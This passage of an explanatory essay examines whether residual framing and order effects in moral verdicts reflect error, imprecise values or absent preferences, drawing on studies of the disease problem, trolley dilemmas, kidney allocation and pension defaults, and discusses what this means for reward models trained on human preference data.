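# When wording and order still decide a moral verdict: error, imprecise values or no underlying preference

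## What is left when wording and order have been accounted for

People sometimes judge the same moral case differently depending on its wording or on what they judged just before it. Researchers can measure the typical effect of a wording or an order and correct for it. Some variation remains after this correction, and it has at least three possible explanations: people may be misreporting a view they hold, their values may not settle the case, or they may have had no view until somebody asked. Which explanation is correct matters to moral philosophers, who use judgments about cases as evidence, and to AI developers, who train models on them.

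The best-known example is a choice between two public health programmes. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% favoured A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% favoured C, although it has the same outcome as A, with 200 people living and 400 dying.

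*Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, Voorhoeve's (2009) interview with Kahneman, sets out the pair's explanation. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, readers tend to count from a baseline in which everyone dies, so 200 survivors look like a gain. When the outcomes are described as deaths, readers tend to count from a baseline in which everyone lives, so 400 deaths look like a loss. People mostly prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average result, but mostly prefer such a gamble to a sure loss. All four programmes have the same average result of 200 survivors.

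Nobody in the study answered both versions, so we can't tell which people's choices depended on the wording. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 in every 100 people would have chosen differently under the other wording, because 72 minus 22 is 50.

### Frames and why they should not matter

A frame is a way of presenting a case (its wording, its place in a sequence, the format of the answer) that leaves the facts unchanged. A framing effect is a change in verdict caused by wording alone, and an order effect is one caused by which cases or options a person saw first.

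The usual example of an order effect is the trolley problem. In one case, a bystander can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. People who judge the bridge case first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly. Expertise gives little protection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* found substantial framing and order effects in professional philosophers' judgments of trolley cases and a version of the disease problem.

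Tversky and Kahneman originally used "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and probabilities. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, define a frame as part of the presentation, observable information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their definition is easier to work with because an experimenter can set the frame, but it requires deciding what is irrelevant. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and ice cream in summer. The season is not a frame, because it changes what the person wants. The same worry applies to the disease problem. If some readers took "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", the two versions gave them different facts, and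 their different answers are not a framing effect.

When the facts really are the same, there is a strong case that the verdict should be too. Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape, where moving may change which of two mountains looks taller without changing which one is taller. Five years later, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, they called this requirement invariance. They noted that everyone accepted it, although other axioms of rational choice had critics. By their test, two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person choosing would agree, on reflection, that they describe the same problem. Similarly, if the rightness of an act depends on what happens to whom, the act cannot be right under one description and wrong under another that agrees about what happens to whom.

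People would satisfy invariance if they translated every problem into a standard form before judging it. Vision works roughly like this, which is why a white plate still looks round and white from an angle in dim light. But people don't do this spontaneously when they make choices. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman describe, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival rates, and markedly more did when they read the same outcomes as death rates. The shift was at least as large among experienced physicians as among patients.

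### The stable value that AI training takes for granted

Much of what AI systems learn about human values comes from answers of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this assumes each person has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly describes the standard view, in which disagreement is noise around a fixed hidden preference and averaging enough labels removes that noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is often used for this step,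 the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the formula has no term for the frame.

Work on explicitly moral choices usually makes the same assumption. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) study choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They point out that the standard approach elicits people's moral preferences once and treats them as fixed, though the same person does not always choose the same patient when shown the same pair again.

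### A model of a verdict

A simple model shows where the frame could enter. Let *y* be a person's recorded verdict on a case, either a rating or a 1 for "permissible" and a 0 for "impermissible". Then

*y* = *v* + *a* + *r* + *e*

Here *v* is the person's value for the case, meaning where they stand on it across frames. The term *a* is the average effect of the wording and order on everyone who saw them, and *r* is specific to this combination of person, case and frame. The term *e* is occasion noise, the variation from answering on one day rather than another. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* gives the example of a judge who is tired one day and rested the next.

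Residual frame dependence, the person-by-case-by-frame term *r*, is the part of a person's frame-driven change of verdict that remains after an analyst has modelled the known effects of wording and order. If some people respond to loss wording in the same way on every case, an analyst with enough cases can model that habit too and exclude it from *r*.

Personality psychologists calculate a simpler term of this type. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, takes a person's score in a situation, subtracts that person's average and the situation's average, and adds back the overall average. Suppose three people rate how acceptable an act is, from 0 to 100, under a more favourable and a less favourable wording. Ana gives 70 and 50, Ben gives 60 and 60, and Chen gives 80 and 40. Each person averages 60, the wordings average 70 and 50, and the overall average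 is 60. Chen's term under the more favourable wording is therefore 80 − 60 − 70 + 60 = 10.

We can correct for the average effect by subtracting 10 points from every rating under the favourable wording and adding 10 to every rating under the unfavourable one. The group averages are then both 60, and Ana's two ratings also match. But Chen's still differ by 20 points, and Ben's, which were the same before the correction, now differ by 20 in the opposite direction. The correction changes everyone's ratings by the same amount, so people still differ just as much in how they respond to the wording. This is also a reason to report each person's raw change alongside *r*, which measures departure from the typical response and is large for Ben even though he gave a rating of 60 both times.

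The leftover term may not be small. Lakey notes that in 22 samples of people reporting their anxiety in various situations, the person-by-situation term accounted for 17% of the variance, against 8% for differences between people and 7% for differences between situations. These figures do not carry over to moral judgment. The calculation comes from the theory of test reliability, where the same kind of interaction, between persons and test items, counts as measurement error. Personality researchers later treated it as a real feature of people. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether the interaction is error or a real feature.

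Separating *r* from *e* takes more data than most studies collect. If a person sees each wording once and gives different answers, the wording may be responsible, or the person might have answered differently the second time even if the wording hadn't changed. Medical researchers have the same problem when they ask whether a drug works better for some patients than for others. *Response heterogeneity*, on personalised medicine in psychiatry and chronic pain, recommends giving each patient both the treatment and the placebo more than once, and *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* makes the same point about repeated trials in single patients. A study of moral verdicts would likewise have to put each wording to the same person several times. Medical designs of this sort need the first treatment to wear off before the next begins, but people remember questions, and a person who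 notices that two are the same may answer the later one just to be consistent. Kahneman told Voorhoeve that asking one person about several cases can elicit very different intuitions from asking different people about one case each.

### One hundred people, two wordings

Take 100 people who judge the same act under both wordings, and set occasion noise aside.

| People | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
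|---|---|---|
| 30 | permissible | permissible |
| 20 | impermissible | impermissible |
| 50 | permissible | impermissible |
| Share saying "permissible" | 80% | 30% |

An analyst can remove the average effect here by moving both rates to the midpoint, 55%, but 50 people still gave two incompatible verdicts. The midpoint isn't necessarily the right figure either, since the data measure the difference between the two wordings but don't show which of them, if either, is neutral. Randomising the wording, so that half of the people see each version, also yields 55% on average, but each of the 50 would still give whichever verdict matched the wording they happened to see.

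In most datasets, unlike this one, each person answers only once, so the analyst sees only that 80% say "permissible" under the favourable wording and 30% under the unfavourable one. Goldin and Reck show how much can still be recovered. They assume that people who answer the same way under both frames reveal their preferences, that people are assigned to frames at random, and that the frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction, which they call frame monotonicity. Under these assumptions, the 30% who say "permissible" under the unfavourable wording would also say it under the favourable one, and the 20% who say "impermissible" under the favourable wording would also say it under the unfavourable one. The remaining 50% would change their answer with the wording. Among those who would not, 30 out of 50, or 60%, say "permissible".

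The running example assumes that all 50 people who changed their verdict moved in the same direction, because the two rates alone don't determine how many people changed. Suppose 60 people had moved with the wording, 10 had moved the opposite way, 20 had always said "permissible" and 10 had always said "impermissible". The rates would still be 80% and 30%, but 70 people would have changed instead of 50.

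Without further assumptions, the method cannot identify the preferences of the 50 who changed their answers. Goldin and Reck's bounds for the share of the whole population that favours "permissible" are 30%, if none of the 50 really favour it, and 80%, if all of them do. Even these bounds assume that everybody has a strict preference one way or the other. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that somebody who thinks inconsistent choosers lack relevant preferences should draw conclusions only about the half who answered consistently.

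In some cases, the 50 may well need no special term. If each person has a hidden score for the act and says "permissible" whenever it is above zero, an equal shift for everyone would flip only the people whose scores are close to zero. On the hidden scale, *r* could then be zero even though half the verdicts changed. But this explanation assumes that the 50 have definite scores near zero, which two verdicts per person do not establish.

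### Response, value and moral fact

When a verdict changes, three things might be unsettled: the person's response, whether their values favour one answer, and the moral fact of whether the act is permissible.

Whether someone answers consistently does not settle whether they have a preference. A tired person with firm values may misread the question and answer inconsistently, while someone with no view at all may answer "impermissible" every time out of caution. Goldin and Reck's method would count the cautious person as having a preference. It would also count an error as a preference when people make the same one under every frame tested.

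The gap between values and moral facts comes up in Kahneman's conversation with Voorhoeve. Kahneman finds pushing the man off the bridge repugnant and says people would not accept a moral system that condoned it, but he calls this a psychological and sociological prediction, not moral knowledge. Voorhoeve replies that he is interested in whether pushing the man is permissible, regardless of who agrees. Arguments from framing effects can blur this distinction. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, discusses Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that such effects make it reasonable to assign moral intuitions a large probability of error. That conclusion concerns how far to trust intuitions and does not support moral indeterminacy, the view that there is no fact of the matter. If anything, it counts against indeterminacy, since an intuition can be in error only if there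 is something for it to get wrong.

The pairs of answers from the 50 people who changed fit three readings. On the error reading, each person has a definite value for the act, and the wording disturbed its measurement. On the imprecision reading, their values rank some options and leave others unranked, and the wording determined which of the unranked options they chose. On the no-preference reading, which Kahneman has endorsed for some framing effects, they had no preference on this question before someone asked it.

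## How often moral verdicts change on retest and across wordings

The last example left out occasion noise, but some of the 50 people who changed their verdict might have done so even if they had read the same wording twice. The retest floor is the rate at which people change their verdict when the same question is repeated.

### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, almost all of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times. Only the characters' names changed, to make people less likely to remember the first session.

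The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged .66, which is hard to interpret by itself. People gave a different rating 49% of the time, and 14% of the time the new rating crossed the midpoint. This reversal rate ranged from 8% in a case where a surgeon could kill one patient to give organs to five others, to 20% in a case where a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so most reversals were larger than a move from 3 to 5.

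Most participants reversed their verdict on at most one of the six dilemmas. About 46% reversed on none, a third on exactly one, and only about 5% on three or more. Judgments about dilemmas also do not seem unusually unstable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that they were about as stable as responses to two standard questionnaires about morality, despite expecting people to waver more on the dilemmas.

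Some participants may have changed their answers for good reasons. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session after another week. A change made for a reason should usually last, but people who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing on it again. The statistical model accounted for some people and some dilemmas being more changeable than others, so the repeated reversals seem to come from how particular people respond to particular dilemmas. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they made 19% of the reversals in the first interval. The repeated reversals are better evidence than these self-reports, which are weak because people don't always know why they changed an answer.

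The reversal rate in the second interval was 12%, so 12% to 14% is a reasonable estimate of the floor for dilemmas of this kind retested after a week. That estimate could be too high for real decisions, since people may answer an online survey less carefully than they would decide whether somebody dies. It could also be too low if some participants remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

### Choosing between kidney patients

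In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated the same questions many more times. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that came up in every session. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and nearly all participants agreed about them. People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on these pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided the group. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the repeated pairs.

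These percentages are not directly comparable with the 14% reversal rate for the dilemmas. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, but two of their answers chosen at random will differ more often. If the answers are independent, the chance that two differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

Carelessness does not seem to explain much of this. After each choice, participants saw which patient they were about to give the kidney to and could go back, but they did so less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair, against 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Complexity does not explain it either, at least if the number of differences between the patients is a fair measure. The patients differed on all five listed features in one of the easy pairs, as well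 as in all three hard ones.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used the weights to score both patients in a pair. On the three divisive pairs, people's answers were less stable when their scores for the two patients were closer together (the correlation between stability and the size of the gap was .43).

Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version with eight features and analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time. The pairs ranged from those with the fewest trade-offs, where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, to those with the most, where the features split four to four. The researchers again measured difficulty by how close the two patients' scores were for each person. In a regression, each one-unit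 increase in difficulty went with a drop of 4.3 percentage points in stability. Answers were also less stable among people who drew on more features and among those who took longer.

They conclude from these associations that the instability is not just random noise. The link with difficulty alone does not establish this, because a constant amount of noise would also reverse verdicts most often in close cases.

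Their other evidence concerns the rules people seemed to follow. For each session, they fitted a statistical model to the person's 60 choices, then checked how far the models from different sessions agreed. They split participants at the median on this measure and on the stability of their answers:

- 147 people had stable answers and stable models. They tended to rely on a few features, and more heavily on the most important one as the sessions went on.
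- 49 had stable answers but unstable models.
- 55 had unstable answers but stable models. They continued to weigh many features in much the same way.
- 153 were unstable on both measures, and the weights they gave to the features moved a lot between sessions.

The last group's values may not have kept changing, because a model fitted to 60 choices is imprecise. Boerstler and colleagues measured this problem in their own data by simulating participants who always applied one fixed rule. In their larger study, models of one type fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only 89% of possible pairs, compared with 80% for real participants. So over half of the apparent change in people's rules could come from the fitting.

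Better evidence of real change comes from how well models predicted people's later choices. Keswani and colleagues trained models on each person's choices and tested them on choices held back from training. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. With a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict an answer that varies at random. But for the 153, errors also became more frequent as the training choices got older, in three of the four sessions tested. Occasion noise alone would produce a high but steady error rate, so the views of at least some of these people probably did drift.

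The 6% to 20% from the kidney studies is, if anything, too high for a retest floor, because it mixes occasion noise with layout effects. To stop people recognising the repeated pairs, both teams shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' left and right positions at random. Layout is itself a frame, since someone who gives more weight to whatever is at the top of the list might pick a different patient just because the order changed. Comparing repeats in which the patients kept their positions with repeats in which they swapped would show how much the swapping mattered. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept the order of their dilemmas fixed, so their 14% is closer to a true floor, although it comes from different cases.

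### Changes between frames

There is far more research on wording than on repetition. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. Each experiment described the same options either by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, or by their bad ones, such as lives lost. When separate groups read the two versions, their average judgments differed by 0.50 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The difference was somewhat larger for the original disease problem (0.55) than for all other cases (0.46). But suspiciously many results were right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and few small studies reported weak effects. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished lowered the estimate to 0.22.

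Neither number measures how many people would change their verdict. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review whose author subtracted one group's rate from the other's and concluded that about 80% of moral intuitions don't change with the frame. As with the 100 people in the earlier example, the same two rates are compatible with very different numbers of changes.

If the two rates are *p* and *q*, the share of people who would change is at least the difference between *p* and *q*, and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. For the disease problem, the minimum is 50% and the maximum is 94%. Even if the two rates are identical, many people may change, as long as equal numbers move each way.

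To narrow this range, researchers have to show both frames to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Their claim that all previous work on moral framing had used separate groups is overstated, since the meta-analysis, which Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on, includes 19 articles in which the same people saw both wordings. The average effect in those articles was 0.67. This figure is not comparable with the 0.50 from separate groups, because it is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes instead of the spread of judgments. It also doesn't show how many people changed their judgments.

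Changing the task can have a larger effect than changing the words. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants in total. Participants considered two acts: killing one person directly to save many others, and killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. Some participants chose which act was more right, and others rated each act. In a third task, called matching, participants filled in a missing number of lives saved to make the two acts equally right. If someone answers 40 for the direct killing, they imply that directly killing one person to save 100 would be better than the indirect killing.

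*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier poster on this research. In one of its studies, 134 undergraduates did the matching task in one session and the choice and rating tasks in another, about two weeks apart. Their answers favoured the direct killing that saved 100 people over the indirect killing that saved five in 86% of cases when matching, but in only 53% when choosing or rating. By the formula above, between 33% and 61% of their verdicts changed with the task.

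Matching may not measure quite the same judgment as the other tasks, because it assumes that some number of lives would be enough. Someone who thinks that no number could justify the direct killing has no natural way to answer. The choice and rating tasks don't have this problem, and their averages were almost identical (54% and 52%), although individuals could still have answered the two tasks differently.

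The poster also describes a reversal that does not depend on matching. When separate groups each rated one kind of act, the direct killing that saved 100 scored well below the indirect killing that saved five (0.13 against 1.32). When people rated the two side by side, the scores were nearly tied, with the direct killing slightly ahead (0.59 against 0.50). The shift between the two conditions is statistically significant.

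Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found similar reversals in three studies with 500 people. The studies compared a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. Participants put more weight on effectiveness when matching than when choosing or rating, which suggests that the task effects are not limited to stories about killing.

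The order of cases matters in legal decisions too. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training. In one study, participants acted as the judge in two applications to court. In each, a man wanted to end his life on hospital premises so that his organs could save two patients. One man had multiple sclerosis and the other had long-term depression. Of the 98 people who saw the multiple sclerosis case first, 61 granted that application. Of the 101 who saw the depression case first, 21 granted that one.

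Across the five studies, order changed verdicts on one case in a pair but had little effect on verdicts on the other. This is a problem for the popular theory that people adjust their second verdict to look consistent with their first, because that should affect both cases. Sometimes the second verdict even moved away from the first. Another theory is that seeing one case makes people notice a consideration they would otherwise have missed in the other. If so, an order effect could be an improvement, since the later verdict takes more into account. But when Troop and Lagnado tried to draw attention to the relevant information directly, they did not get the same effect.

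Each participant saw the cases in only one order, so these results have the same limitation as other comparisons between groups. The participants' lack of legal training may matter less than it seems, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar order effects among philosophers judging trolley cases.

### Subtracting the retest floor

Suppose 100 people judge a dilemma under a favourable wording and, a week later, under an unfavourable one, and 35 change their verdict. Suppose also that 14 would have changed their verdict if the wording had stayed the same, which is the rate in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest. If the overall share saying "permissible" stays constant on a retest with the same wording, equal numbers must move each way, so we can expect seven changes in each direction.

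| | Moved with the wording | Moved against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed between the two wordings | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Expected from repetition alone | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Left over | 17 | 4 | 21 |

The subtraction leaves 21 changes that we can attribute to the wording. These still include the wording's average effect, so not all of them are residual frame dependence. An effect that moved everyone in the same direction could explain all 17 people who moved with the wording, if their views were close enough to the dividing line, but not the four who moved against it.

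This works only if the floor comes from the same kind of people and cases, with the same response format and the same gap between sessions. The choice of case alone can change the answer. If 20% of people changed their verdict between two wordings of the surgeon dilemma, subtracting its floor of 8% would leave 12%. The same rate of change in the gas dilemma would leave nothing, because the floor there is 20%.

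Simple subtraction also assumes that noise and framing never affect the same person. In practice, noise can hide a framing effect. Someone who leans towards "permissible" under one wording and "impermissible" under the other may slip on one occasion and give the same verdict twice. If everyone is equally prone to such slips, and the slips are independent, then

*c* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

where *c* is the share of people who change between wordings, *f* is the retest floor and *s* is the share whose underlying lean depends on the wording. The first part of the sum counts the people whose lean depends on the wording and whose change shows up. The second counts the people whose lean stays the same but who change through noise. Solving for *s* gives (*c* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*), which is 0.21/0.72 in the example, or about 29%. Simple subtraction gave 21%.

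People are not equally prone to slips, though. On the divisive kidney pairs, individual stability ranged from 50%, the rate expected from random answers, to 100%. Suppose that 28 of the 100 people answer at random under either wording and the other 72 never slip. Half of the 28 will change on any repeat, which produces the same floor of 14%, but subtracting those 14 from the 35 changes now gives the correct answer of 21. The same results are therefore consistent with either 21 or 29 people whose verdicts depend on the wording, depending on how slips are distributed across people.

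The calculation also assumes that both wordings are equally noisy. If one is harder to understand, people will make more mistakes when they read it, and the subtraction will include those extra mistakes in the framing effect.

The floor should be subtracted only from a count of people who changed their answers, not from a difference between two averages. In Landy and colleagues' study of undergraduates, the averages for the two kinds of task differed by 33 percentage points. Random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out in averages, so subtracting 14 points from that difference would correct for the same noise twice.

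## Reading the remainder as error around a hidden value

Subtracting the retest floor left 21 or 29 people in 100 whose verdicts depended on the wording. On the error reading, each of them has a definite view of the act, and the wording interfered with measuring it. The random utility model is the standard tool in economics and psychology for recovering preferences from noisy choices, and developers usually train reward models with a version of it.

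### A fixed value and a random disturbance

Suppose a person has a fixed value *v* for an act, which is positive if they consider it permissible and negative if they consider it impermissible. Each time somebody asks, a random disturbance adds to *v*, and the person says "permissible" if the total is above zero. If the disturbance follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then

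*P*("permissible") = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*/*s*))

where *s* is the typical size of the disturbance. For a choice between two options, *v* becomes the difference between their values, and this is the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives it from a fixed utility that each person has for each response. An independent disturbance from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, adds to each utility, and the person picks the response with the higher total. The difference between two such disturbances is logistic.

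The formula also gives the chance that two independent answers from the same person will differ.

| Size of *v* relative to *s* | Share of answers that match the person's value | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no value either way (answers split 50–50) | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

Only the ratio of *v* to *s* affects these numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that multiplying both by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone who often reverses their verdict may therefore have a weak view, or a strong view and a lot of noise.

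Developers of reward models usually fit a single score to each response for everybody. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one common truth. The error reading doesn't require that assumption, because it is only a claim about each person's own value. In the running example, the 30 people who say "permissible" under both wordings and the 20 who say "impermissible" under both may simply disagree.

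### Why close cases change most often

People near the top of the table change their verdicts most, even though their values are stable. The error reading therefore predicts a link between unstable verdicts and difficulty. Keswani and colleagues took that link in the kidney studies as evidence against mere noise.

Part of the association may be built into their measure of difficulty, which uses weights estimated with the Bradley–Terry formula. The estimates depend only on the ratio of value to noise, so a person who answers erratically gets small weights, and every pair then looks difficult for them. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size, and still found less stable answers in close cases.

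Slow answers fit this reading as well. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews evidence that people choose less consistently and more slowly when the options are closer together. The slowing appears in choices about risk and favourite colours, but also when people judge which of two numbers is larger, a question with a correct answer that they know how to find. So the long response times for unusual choices in the kidney studies do not show that people had no value to report.

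Other results from those studies are harder to explain as error. People who drew on more features gave less stable answers, even after allowing for difficulty. An error theorist can reply that weighing more features leaves more room for mistakes, so *s* is larger for these people, but the basic model does not predict this. Some people's rules also seemed to drift between sessions. A fixed value cannot explain that, though a person could have a definite value in each session that changes between sessions.

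Boerstler and colleagues' regression predicts stability of about 86% for a pair whose two patients have exactly equal scores. If people were indifferent and answered at random, the expected figure would be about 60% over the study's 10 to 20 repetitions. It would be above 50% because stability counts whichever patient the person picked more often. The 86% comes from a straight line fitted to all six repeated pairs, and the three easy ones may have pulled it up. But it suggests that many people still leaned clearly towards one patient when the scores were tied. If they have a hidden value, a simple weighted sum of the features doesn't capture it.

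### What averaging removes

If disagreement is error, collecting more answers under a single wording removes only part of it. In the earlier model of a verdict, *y* = *v* + *a* + *r* + *e*, the average of a person's ratings under one wording approaches *v* + *a* + *r* as the number of answers grows. Occasion noise *e* averages out, but the wording's average effect *a* and its particular effect on this person *r* remain because they are the same every time.

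Even occasion noise can mislead if the answers are verdicts rather than ratings. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that a person may choose the option they value less most of the time if the noise is lopsided. Suppose someone's value for an act is −0.5, so they consider it impermissible. The noise is +1 on four occasions out of five and −4 on the fifth, so it averages zero. They will say "permissible" 80% of the time. Averaging their ratings would recover −0.5, but taking their more frequent verdict would get their view wrong. An analyst who treats the more frequent verdict as the person's real one has to assume something about the shape of the noise, usually that it is symmetric.

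Averaging over people has the same limitation. In the running example, 30 people always say "permissible" and 50 say it only under the favourable wording. If a share *q* of the questions use that wording, the share of "permissible" answers is

0.3 + 0.5*q*

Approval is 50% when *q* = 0.4. Below that, the majority verdict is "impermissible", and above it, "permissible". If 30% of the questions use the favourable wording, approval is 45%. A random sample of 100 answers will then show a majority against the act about four times out of five, and a sample of 10,000 will practically always show one. If half of the questions use the favourable wording, approval is 55%, and a sample of 10,000 will practically always show a majority in favour. A larger sample makes us more certain of the majority verdict, but that verdict still depends on the mix of wordings the question writer chose.

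If a model has no term for the wording, its score for the act will depend on the mix of wordings used. On the scale of the formula above, with *s* set to 1, the score would be −0.85 if every question used the unfavourable wording, 0.20 with an even split, and 1.39 if every question used the favourable one. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce people's answers to a majority vote before training. The training data would then contain one verdict when *q* is just below 0.4 and the opposite verdict when it is just above, without recording how close the vote was.

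Randomising the wording evenly prevents anybody from choosing *q* to get the result they want, but it also splits the 50 people who change their answers evenly between the two options, which pulls the total towards one half. Goldin and Reck mention a referendum that needs a supermajority, where this pull could change the outcome. If the threshold were 58%, the act would pass among those who answer consistently, 60% of whom approve, but fail in the full vote with 55%.

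### Learning from people who answer against the frame

Goldin and Reck's method tries to separate preferences from the effect of the frame instead of averaging the two. It makes four assumptions: people are randomly assigned to frames, consistent answers reveal preferences, frame monotonicity holds, and the frame does not change what people want. If all four hold, anyone who answers against the frame must be consistent, and in the running example 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, of consistent people approve.

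Monotonicity may well fail. Someone who suspects that talk of lives saved is meant to win them over might become more critical of the act. In the version of the example where 10 people moved against the wording, 20 of the 30 consistent people approve, or 67%, but the formula still gives 60%. It counts the 10 contrary people both as consistent approvers and as consistent disapprovers, which pulls the estimate towards one half. Without monotonicity, we can only say that at least 60% of the consistent people approve.

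Occasion noise has a similar effect, since someone can answer against the frame by accident. A 7.6% chance of a slip on every answer would produce a retest floor of about 14%, and the formula would then give 57% instead of 60%.

The 60% covers only half of the group. For the whole group, Goldin and Reck's bounds are 30% and 80%, which widen to 10% and 100% without assuming monotonicity. A majority could then choose one answer under each frame even though most people prefer the other. For example, if 60% approved under one wording and 70% under the other, true approval could be as low as 30%.

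We can extend the 60% to everyone only if people's preferences are unrelated to whether the frame affects them. Goldin and Reck call this assumption consistency independence, and they expect it to fail in many applications. People may resist a frame because they feel strongly, and strong views may lean in a different direction from weak ones. Suppose those who condemn the act mostly do so on principle and ignore the wording, while those who accept it do so reluctantly. Acceptance would then be more common among the 50 who changed than among those who didn't. If 80% of the 50 accepted the act, approval in the whole group would be 70%.

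Goldin and Reck's data on pension plans show how much this assumption can matter. At one large American firm, 49% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to opt in, and 86% when they had to opt out. By the formula, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to join. The preferences of the rest are much less certain:

| Assumption about employees whose choice followed the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
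|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original four | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Follow the default when they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

All of these estimates use the same choices. Groups with more consistent employees also had a stronger preference for joining, which counts against assuming that consistency and preference are unrelated. But a comparison between groups can't show what any particular employee wanted.

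Goldin and Reck also propose changing how susceptible people are to the frame, for example by varying the time pressure, and then looking at those who become consistent. If giving people more time narrowed the two approval rates in the running example from 30% and 80% to 40% and 70%, the consistent share would rise from 50% to 70%. Approval under the unfavourable wording would rise by 10 points, so half of the newly consistent people would approve. This is direct evidence about some of the people whose answers had changed with the wording. But it depends on the extra time making people less susceptible without altering what they prefer, which is doubtful for moral questions because someone who thinks about a case for longer may form a new view of it.

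### Evidence that people make mistakes

The strongest argument for the error reading is that people often treat their own inconsistent answers as mistakes. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. Some of the choices were equivalent but presented differently, such as the same gamble shown once as a series of chance events and once as a single list of outcomes with their probabilities. The researchers then put a student's two answers side by side, asked whether it made sense for them to differ, and let the student change either answer, both or neither.

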